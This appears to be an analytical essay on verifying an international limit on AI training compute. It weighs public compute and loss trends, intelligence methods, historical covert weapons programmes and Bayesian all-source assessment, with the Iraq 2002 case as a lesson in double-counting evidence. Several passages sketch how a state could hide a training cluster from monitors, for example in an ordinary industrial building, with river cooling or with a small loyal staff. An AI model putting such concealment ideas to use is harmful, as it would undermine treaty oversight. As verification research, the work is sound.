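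The public can't check METR's reasoning in detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish defended this partly on safety grounds, arguing that a full explanation of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. This worry seems reasonable, and it would apply to a treaty too, because the details that would let outsiders separate better methods from more compute would also help a competitor.

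### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released in November 2026, charts a more direct measure of training, the pre-training loss of its models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. On OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the latest models.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fits two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. If the training method stays the same, loss falls as compute rises, so the faster decline could be a sign of much larger runs.

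The acceleration could also have other causes. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied the delayed research and its spare computing power together. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data. The curve alone is not enough to tell whether larger runs or better methods caused the acceleration, though larger runs would matter a great deal under a training limit and better methods might not matter at all.

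Loss and capability don't reliably move together either. The table gives figures from Kaplan's post, as IT之家 reports them. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

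GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's big pre-training run of that period, but o1 and o3 scored higher. Anyone who assumed that more capable models had more pre-training would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 below both. Earlier GPT models had each been about 100 times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. But Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer.

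### A run that seems to use half the limit

Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 10^26 FLOP and the best public estimate for a new model is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The probability that the developer broke the limit depends on the error in the estimate.

Errors in compute estimates are usually multiplicative, so it helps to work with base-10 logarithms. The limit is twice the estimate, a gap of 0.30 on this scale. If the typical error is a factor of about 3, or 0.5 on the same scale, the limit is 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.6 standard deviations above the estimate. About 27 percent of a normal distribution lies above that point, so there is a 27 percent chance that the developer broke the limit. If the typical error is only a factor of 1.4, or 0.15, the limit is two standard deviations above the estimate and the chance is about 2 percent.

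The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.
- The logarithms of the errors follow a normal distribution, and about two-thirds of them are smaller than the typical error.
- Analysts have no other evidence about the run. In reality, a developer that knows about the limit may aim to stay just under it.
- The estimate and the treaty count the same operations.

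The first and last assumptions are doubtful. Anthropic's disclosures suggest that public estimates can be too high on average, but leaving out artificial data and reward models would make them too low. The next table shows how much this matters.

| Typical error | No bias | Estimates twice too high | Estimates a third too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 27% | 11% | 40% |
| Factor of 1.4 | 2% | Under 0.01% | 20% |

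If the public estimate is unbiased and typically off by a factor of 3, it would have to be about a tenth of the limit before the chance of a breach fell to 2 percent, and about ten times the limit before monitors could be 98 percent sure of a breach. The estimate leaves real doubt across the hundredfold range between those points. A factor of 3 is also fairly optimistic for a model whose developer publishes nothing about its size or training. Outsiders would probably need the developer's own figures to reduce the error to a factor of 1.4.

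### Where trends are still useful

Public trends can still help monitors decide where to look. For example, a country's best models might trail the leaders by about a year for some time before one of its companies releases a model a year ahead of the leaders. If ordinary algorithmic progress is equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute each year, that two-year jump is equivalent to a 36-fold increase. The company may have had a brilliant idea, trained on a foreign model's answers, or done a much larger training run than it declared. A gap that large is well beyond the usual errors and would justify asking the company for its records or looking again at its data centres.

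Smaller or more recent changes are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. The data run to at least November 2025, so a developer could have completed several 90-day training runs between the start of the new trend and the last data point. Whether an acceleration appears also depends on the test. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures but not on the fourth, perhaps because that one allows few attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not trained their models for those conditions.

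Trends in public scores are least useful for models that developers don't release. Kaplan's charts included three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 凤凰网, the November model was considerably more capable than the company's best released model. Outsiders know how these models compare because Anthropic chose to chart them. Thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could see Mythos as a single jump in otherwise steady progress, while the internal models make the acceleration clear.

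A company can also use a large model without selling it. Understanding AI quotes a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Opus and kept it to produce training data and score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Customers could see that Sonnet had improved, but its benchmark scores didn't show that a larger model had helped train it. A covert government project wouldn't need customers. If it also published no papers and submitted no models for testing, it would add nothing to any public trend, even if it had broken the limit many times over.

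## What secret collection can add

A covert AI project that published nothing would still have staff who exchange messages, spend money and run machines that give off heat. Intelligence services could secretly look for these traces. Their findings could help answer questions that public data often leave open: whether a hidden site exists, who runs it, what its chips are doing, and what the country's leaders intend.

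### How feasible the methods are

Scher and Thiergart rated the main methods and expected states could set up each within a year. The last column is a rough guide to the questions each method suits.

| Method | Feasibility | Questions it could help with |
|---|---|---|
| Human sources | High | All four |
| Cyber operations and intercepted communications | High | Who runs a site, what the chips do, what leaders intend |
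| Visible-light and infrared satellites | High | Whether a site exists and is in use |
| Detection of underground construction | High | Whether a site exists |
| Power grid analysis | Medium | Whether a site exists |
| Financial intelligence | High | Who is paying for chips and equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | High | All four |

A "high" rating means only that the method faces no major technical obstacles, not that it would probably find a violation. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the ratings, which assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because a state could hide AI chips among other computers. They think a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered, but a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs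 fewer than 50,000 H100s.

Baker and colleagues give no comparable ratings, but they point out that other countries can't easily check an intelligence service's findings. They suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to expose the other's violations. That is plausible, although each may also have a motive to exaggerate them.

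*How to Catch a GPU* gives the clearest public estimate of what a state could hide. According to the paper, monitors could find most unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100e, but could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. A site with 100,000 H100e could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month. The estimate for unconcealed sites rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

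The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much computing power China could divert to a covert project. According to a reader's comment on *additional research for plan a*, the group's post about open questions, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80 percent range assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both sides act competently. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, in a future with far more chips than today. Monitors might still find the project later, but a tenth of the median amount could do four training runs of 10^26 operations at once. Members of the team had different intuitions and remain very uncertain, according to the post.

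### Human sources

Human sources can answer all four questions if they have the right access. An engineer may know what a cluster is training, but a supplier may know only that someone ordered an unusual amount of cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart also expect human sources to help establish how capable a secret model is, which is otherwise very hard to do if nobody outside the project can test it.

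Intelligence officers may not recognise useful information about AI. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) gives the example of an officer who hears a contact mention extreme ultraviolet lithography, a step in making advanced chips, and doesn't report it. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, wants every officer to have basic AI training, with technical experts available at headquarters.

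AI staff may also have unusual reasons to talk. Mulligan notes that many are conflicted about their work because of the dangers they see in it, and that some may care little about competition between countries. The atomic spies of the 1940s are a partial precedent. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how people inside the Manhattan Project, mostly out of ideological conviction, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb and methods for enriching uranium. The project needed scarce experts too badly to be selective in hiring, and several agencies shared responsibility for catching spies. A covert AI project might face the same shortage, though a state that planned it in peacetime could take longer to vet its staff.

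Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing, so they suggest tracking where these people work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence today, because AI companies already keep much of their research secret.

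Mulligan warns that AI makes it easier to fabricate intelligence. Someone with a plausible job title but no access could use a language model to write consistent reports about a secret cluster and an image generator to fake photographs of it. AI also helps security services search camera footage for meetings between intelligence officers and their agents. Mulligan still expects human sources to become more valuable, partly because intelligence services will need trusted people to check whether other material is genuine. That argument is persuasive for sources with a long record, but a new source reporting on a new project would not have one.

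### Signals and cyber collection

Intercepted messages can connect a building to the organisation that runs it and may reveal why leaders approved the project. Scher and Thiergart would direct this work at AI developers, data centres and chip makers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds financial intelligence, which could detect payments for rented chips or new staff. It recommends that agencies first identify the people and organisations most likely to break the rules and then look for their projects.

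*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is mainly about security devices for chips, suggests going further and penetrating other states' militaries and intelligence agencies. Their files might contain a plan to evade the treaty before anyone had installed a chip, which could give earlier warning than any satellite.

Access to a cluster's computers would provide the most direct evidence of what the chips were doing. Job records could show the length of a run, the number of chips and perhaps the size of the model, which would give a much better FLOP estimate than a picture of the cooling plant. A careful state would disconnect the cluster from the internet, but that would be harder if it split a run across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange data. Encryption would hide the content of that data, but an eavesdropper might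 still notice regular bursts of traffic between the sites.

*How to Catch a GPU* does not give a minimum size for sites that signals collection could detect, because a state can suppress the signals. Failing to detect signals is therefore weak evidence that there is no hidden activity, especially when the state knows that others are listening.

### Military imagery

Military satellites can take sharper pictures than commercial ones. In 2019 President Trump published an American image of a damaged Iranian launch site, and independent analysts estimated that it showed details about 10 cm across, a third of the size of the smallest details visible in the sharpest commercial satellite images. A government can also direct its own satellites to photograph a suspicious site repeatedly, which may be more useful than sharper images for telling when a building starts operating.

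Sharper images help most where a data centre has distinctive equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but would normally have large cooling towers or chiller plants. Only about 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100e usually has an air-cooled chiller like those on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

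A test with an automatic image classifier found a similar cut-off. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to set a firm limit. Sharper images would not solve the problem if small data centres really do look like supermarkets.

Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and show details of about a centimetre, but they see only the outside, and a state can close its airspace. Analysts can also use images to watch existing factories that a state might convert, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes. Converting a factory takes much less visible construction than building a new site, so analysts would have to know in advance which factories to watch.

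### Measuring emissions

Measuring emissions could help with sites that cameras can't see. Scher and Thiergart think states could use existing methods for detecting underground construction to look for buried data centres. These methods show that someone is digging, but may not distinguish a data centre from a bunker or a mine.

Once an intelligence service has found a site, power readings from a hidden sensor nearby might show whether the chips there are training a model, as in simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham. There is no public evidence that any service has obtained such readings.

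A state could also keep the site off the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, with outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes use. A naval reactor would be conspicuous in a desert, but a large military base may already have enough spare power for the cluster.

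### How many people would know

Large AI projects employ hundreds of people, and any of them might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted the names in the published papers on three models.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies use different definitions of a contributor, and their lists leave out many people who could notice a secret site. GPT-4's list excludes the Microsoft staff who provided its infrastructure. Construction workers, guards, maintenance crews, equipment suppliers and accountants may also know something about such a site. Scher and colleagues argue that even a carefully compartmentalised state project would probably involve many people.

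A simple model shows why numbers matter. If each of N people has the same independent chance p of disclosing the project in a year, the chance of at least one disclosure in t years is:

1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

If each of 500 people has a 0.1 percent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one talks is 39 percent after one year and 78 percent after three. With 50 people, it is 14 percent after three years. Vetting that made each person ten times less likely to talk would have almost the same effect as cutting the staff to a tenth.

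The real chance could be much lower. Most workers would see only a small part of the project, and a guard may not know that the computers in the building break a treaty. The same security measures affect everyone, so the individual chances aren't independent. A disclosure also has to reach a foreign government, which has to believe it.

Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink the workforce too. AI already helps build new models, so a future project may need fewer engineers than GPT-4 did. It would still need leaders, and people to install and maintain the hardware.

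### Whistleblowers and interviews

Whistleblower programmes give insiders a safe way to report a violation. Scher and Thiergart propose guarantees of asylum and reporting channels that work under intense state surveillance. Ordinary encrypted messages may not be enough, because a security service could watch an employee's screen. Baker and colleagues suggest that the treaty require companies to send relevant staff on regular visits to a building the verifiers control. All visits would be the same length, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

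Rewards could encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Rewards also attract false claims, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that someone else could confirm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests sting operations, in which investigators posing as recruiters for a covert project look for researchers willing to join it or chip owners willing to sell to it.

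Interviews could yield information even from people who don't intend to reveal anything. An inspector might ask several engineers how many chips they used last month and compare their answers with the company's declaration. The engineers could agree on a false story, but they would have to keep the details consistent. Scher and Thiergart recommend holding interviews in neutral countries and offering interviewees asylum and guarantees of safety.

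Lie detection might make interviews more useful. Mulligan cites a laboratory system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy, and expects it to do worse in real interviews. Even at that accuracy, if 10 of 500 employees were lying, the system would flag about 10 liars and 10 honest people. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

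Under all these programmes, a state can send its declared staff to interviews and hide the covert team. Verifiers could look for missing experts in old publications and on social media, but they would have little chance of identifying a young engineer who had never published.

### Four hidden programmes

Intelligence services don't publish their record of detecting AI projects, so the best evidence comes from older secret programmes. The table gives the time from the approximate start of construction (or, in the Soviet case, of the expanded programme) to the discovery or disclosure that revealed each project's purpose.

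| Programme | What the state hid | How outsiders learned of it | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | Underground uranium enrichment plant | Exiles named the site in 2002 | About 2 years |
| Fordow, Iran | Enrichment plant inside a mountain | Western intelligence; public announcement in 2009 | 2 to 7 years |
| Al Kibar, Syria | Nearly finished nuclear reactor | Satellite images, then photographs from inside in 2007 | About 6 years |
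| Soviet Union | Large biological weapons programme | A defector in 1989 | About 16 years |

An Iranian opposition group revealed the nuclear site at Natanz at a press conference in Washington in August 2002. How it got the information is still disputed, and American intelligence reportedly already knew about the site. The group said the plant would make nuclear fuel. In December a Washington research institute published commercial satellite images and concluded that Iran was building the plant to enrich uranium. Public evidence helped identify the plant's purpose once someone had supplied its location. But Iran had begun its centrifuge work in 1985, so the wider programme had stayed largely hidden for about 17 years.

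Fordow was smaller, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and lay on a Revolutionary Guards base near Qom. The American, British and French leaders announced it in September 2009, days after Iran had told the IAEA about a new plant. American officials said they had been watching it for several years, but their sources remain secret. The table gives a range because Iran said it chose the site in 2007, while the IAEA had evidence of construction there from 2002 to 2004. Commercial satellites had photographed the tunnels, and outside analysts found the images in the archives after the announcement.

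Syria hid a reactor inside a plain building at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert. American satellites had photographed the building by 2005, but analysts couldn't tell what it was for. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside, reportedly by copying a senior Syrian official's files, and bombed the building that September. Before the attack, the public had almost no evidence except unremarkable images of a large building. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites this operation as an example of intelligence agencies identifying a site for the IAEA, but the IAEA received the evidence only in 2008, after the bombing.

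American officials said in 2008 that they had high confidence the Syrian building was a reactor. Even with the photographs, they had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. Analysts of an AI site could face a similar problem if they confirmed that it held thousands of chips but found no sign of a large training run.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons work in the early 1970s, just after signing a treaty that banned it. Much of the work took place in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. The US government suspected a weapons accident, but Western governments learned the scale of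 the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

That case is a warning against relying on staff numbers. Estimates of the programme's workforce reach 60,000 at its peak. If it averaged 20,000 over 16 years, there was one decisive public defection in 320,000 person-years. At that rate, a covert AI project with 500 people would have about a 0.5 percent chance of a similar defection in three years, compared with 78 percent in the earlier example. One defection is a very weak basis for a rate, and other sources may have helped in secret. But a closed state with strict security can evidently keep a huge workforce quiet for a long time.

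Inside information was decisive at Al Kibar and in the Soviet case, and may have been at Natanz. Satellite images were better for establishing that a building existed than for working out its purpose. This supports Baker and colleagues' ranking of intelligence work above satellite images, though the evidence from Fordow is too secret to count for or against it.

### The programmes missing from the record

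These four cases can't show how often intelligence services find hidden programmes, because somebody eventually found all of them. If there were 12 others that nobody discovered, the success rate would be 25 percent instead of 100. Some known cases hint at how much the services miss. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Western intelligence missed an Iraqi project to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, and inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq's defeat.

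The sample also contains only real programmes, so it cannot be used to estimate a false alarm rate. It leaves out cases like the 2002 American assessment, which wrongly concluded that Iraq had active weapons programmes.

Public dates can make discovery look slower than it was, because an intelligence service may know about a site for years before anyone announces it, as apparently happened at Fordow. But the programmes that stayed hidden longest are the most likely to be missing from the record, which makes discovery look faster. Even the two years at Natanz would be long enough for eight 90-day training runs. An AI project would also need time to obtain chips and prepare a building, and those months may be the best chance to catch it.

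### Data centres and weapons plants

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that AI research would be harder to detect than past covert weapons programmes. Its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips. A large training run is easier to find than research because it needs far more power than most weapons laboratories. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would draw about 42 MW on H100s or 20 MW on Rubin chips, while Fordow's centrifuges would probably have needed well under 1 MW.

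Al Kibar shows how a state might conceal that much heat. The reactor would have produced about 25 MW, slightly more than the Rubin run, but the building had no cooling tower. Syria planned to cool the reactor with water piped underground from the Euphrates. Israel destroyed it before it started, so nobody learned whether a thermal satellite would have detected the warm water. A data centre beside a large river could use the same method.

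Nuclear work also leaves radioactive material that is very hard to remove. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at Al Kibar in 2008, after Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building. AI training leaves no comparable residue. If a state finished a training run and moved the chips, inspectors might find an empty hall with a large power supply, and the trained model could be on a few storage drives elsewhere.

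## Combining public and secret evidence into one judgement

A row of chillers or a gap in a chip count can have an innocent explanation, and an informant can be wrong. A government that suspected a violation would therefore weigh public and secret evidence together, in what intelligence services call an all-source assessment. The result depends on how strong each piece of evidence is and whether the pieces have separate origins.

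### From a public signal to a decision

Public data can cover a whole country cheaply, but it often can't show what a building is for. Agents and intercepts may reveal this, but no intelligence service has enough of them to investigate every warehouse. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore suggests using satellite images as a first filter for sites of 10,000 H100e or more, and other methods to confirm what the images show. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise think that without cooperation, states can learn the broad shape of each other's investments in computing and power but can't reliably learn what the computers are doing.

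Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP and requires states to declare any data centre that could complete a run of that size in 90 days. Suppose also that analysts have listed 50 large industrial buildings in one country that have changed owner since the treaty began, and that they expect about one of these buildings to hide a data centre.

A commercial satellite image then shows that one building, a former textile mill, has gained a substation and enough chillers for about 42 MW of equipment. That would support 32,000 H100s, the number needed for a 90-day run at the limit. Public trade records show that a chip dealer renting an office next to the mill imported about 32,000 more chips than auditors have found at its customers' sites.

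The intelligence service now focuses secret collection on the mill. It orders thermal images at different times of day, searches intercepted messages for the address, and asks its agents about new tenants in the area. An electrician reports that the mill contains racks of AI servers and that soldiers guard the door.

Analysts check this report against public records. Job adverts may mention liquid cooling, the company register may list the tenant, and older images may show whether the guard post existed when the electrician claims to have seen it. Analysts also look for innocent explanations, because some factories and cryptocurrency mines draw power day and night too. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an American government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average, so a single mine could easily be as large as the mill.

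At the end of the cycle, the government can clear the mill, keep watching it, or challenge the other state. A challenge might start with a question and lead to a demand for an inspection. Clearing a site is never quite final, because the owner could install AI chips later. The cycle can also start with a secret tip that analysts check against public images.

A mill is a realistic place to hide a data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that hiding a data centre in an ordinary industrial building is easier than putting it underwater or underground. The equipment can arrive in normal deliveries, staff attract little attention, and little construction is needed. The finished site may be easier to detect than an underwater one, but the builders avoid a conspicuous operation at sea.

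### Working out the probability

Bayes' rule gives a way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the mill contains an undeclared AI data centre than if it doesn't. One hidden site among 50 buildings gives a starting probability, or prior, of 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49. Suppose the images have a likelihood ratio of 3, the missing chips 4 and the electrician's report 8.

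| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Images (× 3) | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| Images and missing chips (× 4) | 12 to 49 | 20% |
| All three, independent electrician (× 8) | 96 to 49 | 66% |
| All three, prompted electrician (× 2) | 24 to 49 | 33% |

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether there is a violation, one piece does not make another more likely. Suppose an intelligence officer showed the electrician the satellite image and asked whether the mill was a secret data centre. The electrician might have agreed in order to please the officer or get paid. If the same statement then multiplies the odds by only 2, the probability of a violation is 33 percent instead of 66.

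The prior matters as much as the evidence. With a prior of 10 percent, the same evidence would give a probability of 91 percent if the electrician was independent and 73 percent if not. With a prior of 0.5 percent, it would give 33 and 11 percent. Analysts therefore have to account for how they came to look at the mill. Suppose they picked it from 1,000 equally plausible buildings because its picture looked suspicious, and expected one of the 1,000 to be a hidden site. The prior would then be 0.1 percent, and the result would be only 9 percent even with an independent electrician.

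### Where likelihood ratios come from

Nobody has published measured likelihood ratios for hidden AI data centres, so analysts would have to build them from partial data and judgement.

For images, surveys of ordinary buildings can supply the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how often a feature appears on buildings that don't hide a data centre. Suppose that 90 percent of data centres with 10,000 H100e have a cooling tower. Only 3 percent of smaller American commercial buildings have one, as noted earlier, so a tower on such a building would have a likelihood ratio of 30. *How to Catch a GPU* gives a figure of 43 percent for buildings above 18,500 square metres, which lowers the ratio to about 2. If a state avoided towers and only 20 percent of its hidden sites had one, a tower on a large building would be evidence against a hidden data centre, because ordinary large buildings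 would have towers more often.

Failing to find a hidden site is also evidence. If images would reveal 90 percent of hidden sites of a certain size, finding nothing should cut the odds that such a site exists to roughly a tenth of what they were. But the image classifier described earlier missed all four data centres below 10 MW in its sample. Four misses are statistically compatible with a true detection rate from zero to about 53 percent, so finding no small site could do anything between leaving the odds unchanged and cutting them by about half.

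**Missing chips.** The ratio for a gap in a chip count depends on the error in the count. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the gap is exactly as large as the suspected cluster, the likelihood ratio is:

exp(gap² / (2 × error²))

A gap of 32,000 chips with a typical error of 19,000 gives a likelihood ratio of about 4, but doubling the error lowers the ratio to 1.4. A count of one dealer's imports might be accurate enough to be useful, but the worldwide balance is not, because its error could be millions of chips.

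A count of missing chips also doesn't show which building they are in. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that around a million will remain unaccounted for worldwide even after further tracing, which gives only a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. In the invented case, the factor of 4 applies to the mill only because the dealer has an office next door. If that office has nothing to do with the mill, the factor is too high.

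**Human sources.** The weight of a human source's report depends mainly on how likely the source would be to tell the same story if it were false. Suppose an honest electrician would report a data centre only if it existed, while a fabricator would report one whether or not it existed. If there is a one-in-eight chance that the electrician is a fabricator, the report's likelihood ratio is 8. If leading questions raise that chance to one in two, the ratio falls to 2. More reports from the same person don't raise the ratio, because a fabricator can keep producing them.

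Hearing nothing from human sources is also evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect such sources to add confidence that no secret project exists, but how much they add depends on their access. If a network of agents had a 30 percent chance of hearing about the mill, hearing nothing would reduce the odds of a secret project by only 30 percent.

These ratios are rough, so the final figure is less exact than it looks. If each of the three could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and the errors are independent, their product could be wrong by a factor of about 3.3. The 66 percent would then become a range of 37 to 87 percent, and uncertainty about the prior would widen it further.

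### How dependence weakens a layered system

The same problem affects claims about how well a set of methods would work together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that its proposed methods together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, but they describe their six layers of verification as largely independent.

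Suppose three methods each miss half of all hidden sites. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same site only one time in eight. But if the same precaution defeats all of them, all three will miss the site half the time. This is a concern for the three layers that Baker and colleagues base on personnel (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work). A state that staffed its project with a few loyal, well-paid engineers would weaken all three. Chip monitoring devices would not depend on the engineers' loyalty, but they can only be attached to chips that have been found.

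### The American assessment of Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, had started making chemical weapons again and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The President set up the WMD Commission to find out why, and its *Case Study* of Iraq shows that much of the evidence was less independent than it looked.

The biological assessment relied mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile weapons laboratories. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost 100 of his reports. The October assessment attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but the three sources besides Curveball had provided only one report each. One of them later withdrew the story. The DIA had already declared another a fabricator in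 May 2002 but had not recalled that source's report, so analysts used it again. The remaining source also proved problematic.

Many reports can be very misleading if analysts treat them as independent when they are not. A hundred independent reports with a likelihood ratio of just 1.1 each would multiply the odds almost 14,000-fold, but a hundred reports from one person who may be fabricating them are together no more credible than that person. Repeated articles on a topic in the President's daily briefings similarly gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from one source.

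American officials also had little chance to test Curveball's credibility. A foreign intelligence service handled the interviews and refused the Americans direct access, and the DIA thought checking the source was the analysts' job. One CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons was built on the confidence about biological ones. Curveball's story had therefore influenced two conclusions that seemed to support each other.

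After the invasion of Iraq, troops found two trailers that the CIA believed were mobile weapons laboratories. Curveball recognised parts in photographs of them as similar to those in his earlier reports. The identification still relied on his word, although it looked like physical confirmation. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen.

In satellite images, analysts saw a type of tanker truck that Iraq had used for chemical weapons in the 1980s. They took the trucks as evidence of chemical weapons, took the number of trucks as evidence that Iraq's forces already had these weapons, and concluded that Iraq must have restarted production. But the trucks may have carried water or firefighting equipment instead. Even if each of the three inferences had been 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three were right would have been only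 51 percent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, a Senate committee called this mistake "layering", because analysts built new assessments on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward.

The trucks also seemed to become more active from March 2002. The United States began taking many more pictures of suspected weapons sites that month, and the commission thinks this may explain at least part of the apparent increase. Lorry traffic at the mill could also seem to rise if an intelligence service started photographing the site weekly instead of every three months. Analysts could avoid this error by counting lorries per image.

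Analysts also explained away evidence against their view. Curveball had described the route mobile laboratories took at one site, but images showed a wall blocking it. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. When searches failed to find the laboratories, the CIA took this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

The nuclear assessment had a similar weakness. It relied on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. These agencies dismissed that as a cover story, although the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as ones Iraq already used in rockets. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that specialists in the State and Energy departments had disagreed with the centrifuge theory, and that the IAEA reported in March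 2003 that it had no evidence of any use other than rockets.

It was reasonable for the agencies to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors, and they had badly underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Only a few of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of the decisions to stop the weapons programmes. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. It mainly criticised the analysts for not recognising how weak their evidence was and not telling policymakers.

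### Guarding against the same mistakes

Tracing sources is the most direct remedy for double counting. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, require analysts to describe a source's access, motives and possible bias. For the mill, they would also need to know what the electrician had seen or heard before making the report. They could then group the evidence by origin and give each group one likelihood ratio. If a newspaper article, a government briefing and an agent's report all come from the same satellite image, they count as one piece of evidence. If a source turns out to be a fabricator, the agency that circulated the reports has to recall them from everyone who received them.

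The standards also require analysts to consider plausible alternative explanations and to identify signs that would make each more or less likely. The next table lists these explanations and signs for the mill.

| Evidence | Hidden AI data centre | Cryptocurrency mine | Factory running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| New substation | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Constant heat | Expected | Expected | Expected |
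| Link to missing AI chips | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Soldiers at the door | Plausible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Regular deliveries of raw materials | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |

The substation and the heat fit all three explanations, so collecting more evidence of either would barely help. A record of deliveries and the link to the missing chips would be much more useful. Even a confirmed AI data centre might only be serving customers, so analysts would need further evidence to show that it had trained a model above the limit.

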